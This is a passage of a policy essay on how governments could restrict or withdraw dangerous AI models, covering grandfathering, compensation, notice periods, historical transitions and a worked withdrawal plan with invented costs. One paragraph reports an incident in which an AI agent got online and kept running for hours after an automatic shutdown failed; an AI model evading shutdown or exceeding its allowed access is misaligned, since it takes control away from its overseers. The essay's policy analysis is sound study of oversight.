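Giving an agency the power to restrict AI systems before it is needed means that opponents have to overturn a restriction, rather than supporters having to pass one. Suppose a new restriction needs the approval of two legislative chambers and a president, each 70% likely to agree. If their decisions are independent, it passes 34% of the time. If an agency already has the power and is 70% likely to use it, and politicians are 80% likely to let its decision stand, the restriction takes effect 56% of the time. In practice the same voters and lobbyists would press the agency and the politicians, so the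 gap would be smaller.

The person responsible may also refuse to act. Congress set a date and a condition in the TikTok law, and the president still left it unenforced for a year. A clear trigger makes refusal more embarrassing, because everyone can see when it has been met. "The government's testers find that the model substantially helps a novice make a biological weapon" is a better trigger than "the model poses an unacceptable risk". A trigger this specific would miss a danger nobody had thought of, so a law might also need a broader emergency power with a short time limit.

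A power to shut down AI systems is also of little use if the shutdown mechanism fails. In OpenAI's September incident, monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that American lawmakers were pushing for AI kill switches that same month. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. But a fast shutdown doesn't help much if people can't cope afterwards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence among the reasons an off switch may not be enough.

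### Grandfathering and its costs

Grandfathering means exempting things already in use from a new rule. Legislators have to decide exactly what is exempt, on what date it must have been in use, and what would end the exemption. Deciding what to exempt is awkward for AI. If the law exempts a product such as ChatGPT, the developer can put a new model behind the old name. If it exempts a specific set of weights, the developer could lose the exemption by making a safety fix that changes them.

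The AI Act exempts high-risk systems already in use until developers change them significantly. This gives developers some reason to avoid improvements, including ones that would make a system safer. General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have a temporary exemption and must comply by 2 August 2027.

Companies may also rush to release products before the cut-off so that they are exempt. In September 1994 the United States banned the manufacture of many semi-automatic "assault weapons" and of magazines holding more than ten rounds, but let people keep and resell those already made. Jeffrey Roth and Christopher Koper found in *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (1999) that manufacturers had increased production before the law took effect, making more than twice as many of the main banned types in 1994 as in an average year between 1989 and 1993. Prices rose before the ban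 and then fell back, partly because so many exempt guns were available. When the law expired ten years later, millions of exempt magazines were still in circulation.

A rush to beat the deadline could matter more with AI, because a single model finished the day before could serve a billion people. Barnett expects a similar rush from governments, which might stockpile chips if they saw a global ban coming. A legislature can limit the rush by setting the cut-off at the date it announces the bill, but developers who had already begun an expensive training run in good faith would then have a fair complaint.

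Exemptions also protect established companies. From 1970 the US Clean Air Act set stricter standards for new power plants than for existing ones, and electricity companies kept old plants running longer. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) estimated that such rules made the companies' equipment about three years older on average. A limit on training could let the companies with the best models keep selling them while barring newcomers from training anything better. Users would then have fewer good alternatives and could come to depend more on the exempt models.

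### When the model already in use is the danger

Suppose hospitals, schools and small firms have been adopting a model for two years, and researchers then discover that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen when combined with a new laboratory tool. A ban on training larger models would not reduce this risk. Grandfathering makes the problem worse because the exemption covers the dangerous model and has allowed more people to come to rely on it.

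A filter might solve the problem if the developer runs the model on its own machines and the dangerous requests are easy to recognise. Leaving material out of the training data would require the developer to train a new model. A power granted in advance would let the government act quickly, but each clinic would lose as much as under a new law. Barnett permits continued use of existing models only because he assumes they are not catastrophically dangerous. If they were, he would monitor the chips that run them, including small clusters, though he thinks this may be prohibitively difficult.

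A strict limit on training could remove the best fallback if an existing model proves dangerous. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it could offer users newer models instead. If governments froze development, the only substitutes for a dangerous model might be older, weaker ones. A limit on training should therefore let developers build safer replacements that are no more capable than the models people already use, and governments should have those replacements tested before an emergency.

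## Designing a fair transition

When people already use a dangerous system, a government has to take something away from them, but it can choose how. In a fair transition, nobody bears an unreasonable share of the burden, and the people who lose most have a say in how the system is withdrawn. Trade unions developed this idea, which they call a "just transition", for workers in polluting industries. Under a just transition, workers get a secure route into other jobs, and the government negotiates the terms with unions and employers, as Bolet, Green and González-Eguino explain in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy* (2023).

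A fair transition has two aims: justice for the people who lose from a rule, and enough political support to keep the rule in force. A government can achieve one without the other. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament paid £20 million, almost 40% of the government's budget, to the slave owners. The enslaved people got nothing, and everyone except the youngest children had to keep working for years as "apprentices". The payment won votes in the House of Lords, where many plantation owners sat, but it compensated the wrong people. Helping uninsured asthma patients pay for more expensive inhalers would have been just, but the ban on the older ones didn't depend on it, because these patients were too few and scattered to threaten the ban.

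### The dispute over compensation

Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, is sceptical about relief for people who lose from a new rule. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) treats a change in the law as another business risk, which markets usually handle better than governments. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003) compares relief to flood aid. If taxpayers cover the damage after every flood, people build too much beside rivers. Similarly, a manufacturer that expects compensation if its product turns out to be harmful will invest too much in making it.

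Suppose a firm can spend €100,000 on rebuilding its work around an AI system. It will earn €130,000 if the system stays legal and nothing if the government withdraws it, which has a 30% chance of happening. On average it would earn 0.7 × 130,000 = €91,000, less than it spent, so it should not invest. If the government promises to refund half the outlay after a withdrawal, the average rises to 91,000 + 0.3 × 50,000 = €106,000 and the firm invests. Taxpayers pay the extra €15,000 on average, and the promise leads one more firm to depend on a system the government may need to withdraw.

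Michael Trebilcock, a law professor in Toronto who wrote *Dealing with Losers* (2014), is more concerned with how reforms get passed. In *The political economy of policy transitions*, he complains that economists often show that a policy is wasteful and then expect politicians to drop it, but people who invested under the old rules fight to keep them. He thinks reform becomes feasible when leaders combine relief with an appeal to voters' values. The relief need not be money. For example, an extract from the book in *Policy Options* notes that doctors and lawyers usually keep the right to practise when their profession raises its entry requirements.

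Trebilcock's argument limits Kaplow's, because refusing relief discourages reliance only if people believe that the government will carry out the withdrawal. Suppose that without relief, opponents would block the withdrawal half the time. The firm's risk of losing the system then falls from 30% to 15%. It can expect 0.85 × 130,000 = €110,500, so it goes ahead without any promise of compensation.

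Kaplow counters that relief can buy off opponents of bad reforms as well as good ones. It also tends to go to losers with influence, as it did in 1833. And an industry that expects payment for losing its privileges has more reason to lobby for them in the first place.

Kaplow's argument against compensation is weaker for people who can't foresee the risk. In *Legal Transitions, Rational Expectations, and Legal Progress*, Logue (2003) finds the case against relief strong only where people can predict how the law will change and the change is likely to be an improvement. One of his two examples is manufacturers facing new safety rules based on sound science. An AI developer is in much the same position, because it tests its own models and usually knows more about them than any regulator. A clinic that bought a note-taking service may not even know which model the service uses, so refusing to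 compensate it would not have made it more careful. Kaplow's argument therefore applies to the developer, while Trebilcock's argument for compensation applies to the clinic, at least the first time a model is withdrawn. After several withdrawals, a large firm that builds everything on one model will have little excuse for not foreseeing the risk.

A government can help the clinic without encouraging too much reliance. It can announce a warning date, after which new users get help finding a fallback but no money. It can also pay flat sums instead of refunding each user's actual loss. Kaplow describes flood insurance that pays according to the height of the water, so that owners still gain from protecting their buildings. Suppose one clinic kept up its manual routine and loses €10,000. A similar clinic let its routine lapse and loses €30,000. If both receive €20,000, the first ends up €10,000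 ahead and the second €10,000 behind. The sum should still vary with things a clinic can't control, such as how many of its patients need an interpreter.

### Notice and deadlines: Britain's telephone switch-off

Early notice gives people time to find a fallback, and a phase-out date motivates them to look for one. Both measures have run into problems in Britain, where phone companies are replacing the old copper telephone network with calls over the internet. The industry chose to do this because the network was wearing out, not as a safety restriction, but the change still removes something that some people's lives depend on. About 2 million people, most of them older or disabled, use telecare, such as an alarm button that calls for help through the landline, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Telecare National Action Plan* (2025).

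*UK transition from analogue to digital landlines* records that phone companies announced in November 2017 that they would close the analogue network by the end of 2025. Despite eight years' notice, the companies often didn't know which customers had telecare alarms, and councils, which knew many of them, didn't always share their lists. Alarms designed for the old lines also fail more often on the new ones. In December 2023 the companies stopped forcing customers to switch after several "serious incidents" in which alarms had failed, according to LBC's *Telecoms firms agree digital landline migration pause amid safety alarm concerns* (2023). A small number of people died. The industry later moved the deadline to 31 January 2027. The government now expects that no telecare user will switch until someone has confirmed that the alarm works.

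The delay was justified, but it had its own dangers. In a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 2nd June 2025* (2025), a minister reported more than 2,600 major faults on the old network in a year, each affecting at least 500 customers. Telecare users were among those at risk.

The last customers are the slowest to move. About 2.5 million analogue phone lines were left in the UK in April 2026, when *Openreach Pilot Emergency UK Phone Lines for 2027 Analogue Switch-Off* (Jackson, 2026) described a plan to test an emergency phone line in two areas. By late September fewer than 1.5 million were left. At that pace, around 600,000 would remain on closing day. Telecompaper's *Ofcom secures telecare customer commitments from BT* reports that the regulator had found weaknesses in how BT, the largest phone company, checked whether customers had telecare alarms. *Minister seeks assurances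 on PSTN Switch-Off with 96% already switched* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that a minister was still asking the companies for assurances on 30 November, when the switch was 96% complete.

Households that miss the deadline will get the emergency line as a guaranteed fallback. It will cost phone companies £35 a month before tax, more than a modern line, so they have a reason to keep moving people off it. Businesses don't get the same protection, even though some of their old lines connect alarms, card machines and emergency phones in lifts. *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off* (Jackson, 2026) warns that the owners may have forgotten about these lines.

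A regulator withdrawing an AI model would have the same trouble finding the people most at risk. The developer has a list of its customers, but one of them may be a software company that sells an interpreting service to hospitals, and the developer wouldn't know about the patients who rely on it. A government should therefore find out who depends on a model before setting the final date for its withdrawal, if the danger allows enough time.

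### The other tools, and how each can fail

An essential-use exemption, like the one for asthma inhalers, fails if it becomes permanent. Farmers used methyl bromide, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to kill pests in soil. The treaty required rich countries to give up most uses of it by 2005 but allowed exemptions that governments had to keep justifying. The United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its baseline in 2005 and ended the last of them only after 2016. Expiry dates shrank the exemptions, but a decade is far too long for a dangerous AI model. An AI exemption should name the user and the task and should lapse automatically. The regulator should also pay someone to develop a fallback, because a clinic allowed to keep the model has little reason to look for one.

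Kaplow ranks the forms of relief by how much harm they allow to continue. He prefers compensation, because the harmful product disappears at once. Grandfathering lets existing users continue using it, and a delay also lets new users start. He also thinks a partial rule now is often better than a full rule later, because the first steps tend to do the most good. But *On optimal legal change, past behavior, and grandfathering* argues that exempting existing users is sometimes right, because adapting is expensive and their past compliance may already prevent part of the harm. A clinic that already runs its model behind a strict filter might qualify for such an exemption.

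A guaranteed fallback can fail because it is too small. A telephone interpreting service that handles ten clinics well may be overwhelmed if 200 call on the same morning. Funding can also arrive late or run short, as it did for the rural American carriers that had to replace Huawei equipment.

The evidence on retraining is mixed. Peter Schochet and colleagues (2012) evaluated the American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade and found that participants were earning less than similar workers four years later, partly because they had spent time training instead of working. Benjamin Hyman (2018) compared workers whose applications went to lenient officials with workers whose applications went to strict ones, which is closer to random assignment. He found that those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years. Most people who lose an AI tool would have an easier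 task, since they would be relearning part of their own job instead of learning a new trade. Retraining would still be too slow if the tool were withdrawn suddenly.

Governments can also require users to prepare. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm that relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical or important function must have a documented and tested plan for leaving that supplier. The firm must identify alternatives and be able to switch without disrupting its business or worsening service to customers. Its contract must oblige the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period.

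DORA would be a good model for hospitals and public services that rely on AI, with two changes. A bank's exit plan may rely on a rival supplier and on the transition period. A hospital's plan should rely on neither, because a government might withdraw every model above some level of capability, and an urgent danger would not allow time for a transition. The plan should therefore include a day of working without any frontier model, since an untested plan may fail the first time anyone needs it.

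### Spain's coal agreement

The best evidence that compensation can win votes comes from Spain. In October 2018, after six weeks of talks, a new Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close 28 coal mines by the end of 2019. An estimated 1,677 people would lose their jobs. Miners who were over 48 or had worked for 25 years could retire early. Younger miners got €10,000, plus 35 days' pay for each year worked, and access to retraining. The government promised €250 million for the mining areas by 2027, or about €149,000 per lost job, though much of it was meant for new businesses and restoring the land.

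Spain held an election six months later. Bolet and colleagues compared the Socialists' vote share since 2008 in 108 mining municipalities and 416 others in the same three provinces. The party gained in both groups, but by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining areas (margin of error about 0.5 to 3.1). Governments usually lose votes where jobs disappear. One study they cite found that Spain's governing party lost 1.6 points in places where a company had moved jobs abroad.

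The payments to miners don't seem to explain the gain, which was no larger in places with more miners. The unions, which held local meetings to explain the deal, may have mattered more. The gain was about 1.8 points larger in Asturias, where more miners belonged to unions, than in the other two provinces. Asturias may differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. In interviews, union and business negotiators said they had wanted a later closing date but respected the minister for being honest about it. They also valued the investment in their towns.

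The Spanish coal industry was already failing. It depended on subsidies, and the European Union would let uncompetitive mines keep receiving them only if they closed by the end of 2018. Neither the companies nor the unions had much hope of saving the mines. By contrast, AI companies are growing, and they and their customers might reasonably expect to defeat a withdrawal. The election also came before the government had spent most of the money, so voters were rewarding the government for a promise. Coal's share of Spain's electricity did keep falling, from 14.3% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*.

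### Carbon rebates in France and Canada

People in France did not believe that compensation for a carbon tax would leave them better off. The government had planned to nearly double its carbon tax between 2018 and 2022, but it dropped the plan in November 2018 after the mass "yellow vest" protests. A few months later, the economists Douenne and Fabre asked more than 3,000 people about a different tax, which would add 11 cents to a litre of petrol and return all the money as €110 a year for each adult (*Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion*, 2022).

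A couple would receive €220, enough to cover the extra cost of 2,000 litres of petrol. Heating would cost more too, but Douenne and Fabre calculated from household spending data that 70% of households would gain overall. Only 14% of survey respondents expected to gain, and only 10% approved of the plan.

To find out whether these beliefs caused the opposition, Douenne and Fabre also offered versions in which only poorer people got the payment. They varied the income limit at random, so two people with the same income could differ in whether they qualified. By comparing such people's answers, the researchers estimated that convincing people they would gain raised acceptance by 50 percentage points. But people were hard to convince. They accepted bad news about the tax and tended to dismiss good news, especially if they already opposed it. The survey took place during the protests, and in calmer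 times about half of French people have accepted a higher carbon tax.

From 2019 Canada's federal government put a charge on fuel in provinces without a similar scheme and returned about 90% of the money to households as a rebate. By 2024 the charge added nearly 18 cents to a litre of petrol, and a family of four in Ontario received $1,120 a year. Parliament's budget officer calculated that most households got back more than they paid directly. His wider estimate, which included lost wages and profits, was much less favourable. Opponents of the charge often quoted that estimate, which he admitted in 2024 contained an error.

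Canadians noticed the carbon charge more than the rebate. The first rebates came as part of income tax refunds, and later ones were quarterly bank deposits, often with labels that didn't mention carbon. *Limited Impacts of Carbon Tax Rebate Programmes on Public Support for Carbon Pricing* (Mildenberger et al., 2022) found that many people didn't know they had received anything, and that telling them the true amount did little to increase support. In late 2023 the government exempted heating oil, which is most common in the Atlantic provinces, and people who heated with gas elsewhere complained of unfair treatment. A new prime minister, Mark Carney, ended the consumer charge in April 2025, just before an election, but kept the carbon price for large industrial polluters, which voters hardly see.

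High inflation and a long opposition campaign also hurt the Canadian charge, so its repeal doesn't prove that rebates fail. Still, the carbon rebates differed greatly from Spain's approach, which promised a lot to a small number of people in known places, through unions they trusted, before the mines closed. The rebates spread small sums over millions of people, who had to take the government's word that they would come out ahead.

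The 200 or so clinics that might depend on an AI model are more like the miners, and a government could negotiate with their associations. People who use the model to write invoices are more like the drivers. Douenne and Fabre found that a lack of alternatives, such as public transport, was a major obstacle to changing people's habits. A replacement that works on the first day would probably do more for these users than a small payment they may not notice.

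### A worked withdrawal

This example again involves a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen using a new laboratory device. This time the device goes on sale in a year, and the model's customers are 10,000 small firms and 200 clinics. Equally capable models have the same flaw, so the best AI fallback is a weaker model. The figures that follow are invented.

On the first day, the regulator stops the developer from accepting new customers and requires it to block biology questions from all users. This partial restriction immediately removes some of the danger without disrupting most users. The regulator then asks customers what they use the model for and what they could use instead, and sorts them into four groups.

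| Group | Customers | One year | 90 days | One day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with light use, such as invoices | 8,000 | Off by month 3, €300 each | Off by day 14, €300 each | €500 each |
| Firms that have rebuilt their work around it | 2,000 | Off by month 6, €4,000 each | Off by day 45, €6,000 each | €9,000 each |
| Clinics that use it for notes | 150 | Off by month 6, €10,000 each | Off by day 45, €16,000 each | €25,000 each |
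| Clinics that use it as an interpreter | 50 | Off by month 12, €120,000 each | Off by day 90, €180,000 each | €250,000 each |
| Hardship fund and running costs | | €2 million | €4 million | €7 million |
| Total | 10,200 | €19.9 million | €29.8 million | €45.3 million |
| Average per customer | | €1,950 | €2,920 | €4,440 |

In the one-year plan, light users leave the model first because they lose least. They get a subscription to the weaker model and a helpline, which together cost €300. Starting with this group takes 78% of customers off the model within three months. It also addresses the risk of misuse early, because an attacker could easily pose as a small firm, while a regulator can check that a clinic is real. The other firms get €4,000 each to adapt their software and retrain staff, and clinics that use the model for notes can hire typists.

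The 50 clinics that use the model as an interpreter get an essential-use exemption. They may use it only for interpreting, on a monitored service, and only staff registered with the regulator may log in. Meanwhile, the regulator pays for video interpreters and a small translation model with no knowledge of laboratory methods. In month nine, each clinic works for a day with only these fallbacks. If the test goes badly, the regulator has three months to fix them, because it can't extend the exemption once the device is on sale.

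These clinics make up 0.5% of the customers and receive 30% of the money, while the light users make up 78% and receive 12%. This is fair because the clinics would lose far more, but an opponent could easily tell 8,000 firms that the government had neglected them. A hardship fund helps people who fall outside the groups, such as a blind bookkeeper who needs the model to read scanned receipts. The developer should pay for the plan, since it was best placed to foresee the danger, but the government should advance the money so that no clinic has to wait for a lawsuit to end.

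### With 90 days, or only one

If the device will go on sale in 90 days, the steps stay in the same order, but the plan loses most of its spare time. The regulator has to negotiate with the clinics' associations while moving customers off the model. It hires interpreters at emergency rates and tests the fallback on day 60, which leaves a month to fix any problems. Firms that aren't ready by day 45 lose the model anyway and can apply to the hardship fund. The total cost rises by half, to €29.8 million.

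If someone already has the device, the regulator switches the model off for everyone that evening. There is no time to check that a special service for clinics would be secure, so clinics lose their exemption too. They have to use telephone interpreters, postpone appointments that can wait and send urgent patients to hospitals with staff interpreters. Some will ask relatives to translate, which risks serious mistakes. Compensation can come only afterwards. The €45.3 million leaves out the harm to patients who get worse care in the meantime, and money may not be able to repair that harm.

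A legislature can fix the groups and the flat payments by law in advance, so that users know what they will get and nobody has to bargain in an emergency. It can also require exit plans. Suppose each of the 50 clinics spent €5,000 a year on a standing contract with an interpreting service and a yearly drill, and that this cut the cost of a one-day withdrawal from €250,000 to €150,000 per clinic. The plans would cost €250,000 a year in total and save €5 million in an emergency, so they would be worth the money if the chance of an emergency was above 5% a year. That threshold would be much lower if the benefit to patients were also counted.

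The same duty would make little sense for the light users. Even if a plan cost each firm only €100 a year and prevented the whole €500 loss, it would pay for itself only if the yearly chance of a sudden withdrawal were at least 20%.
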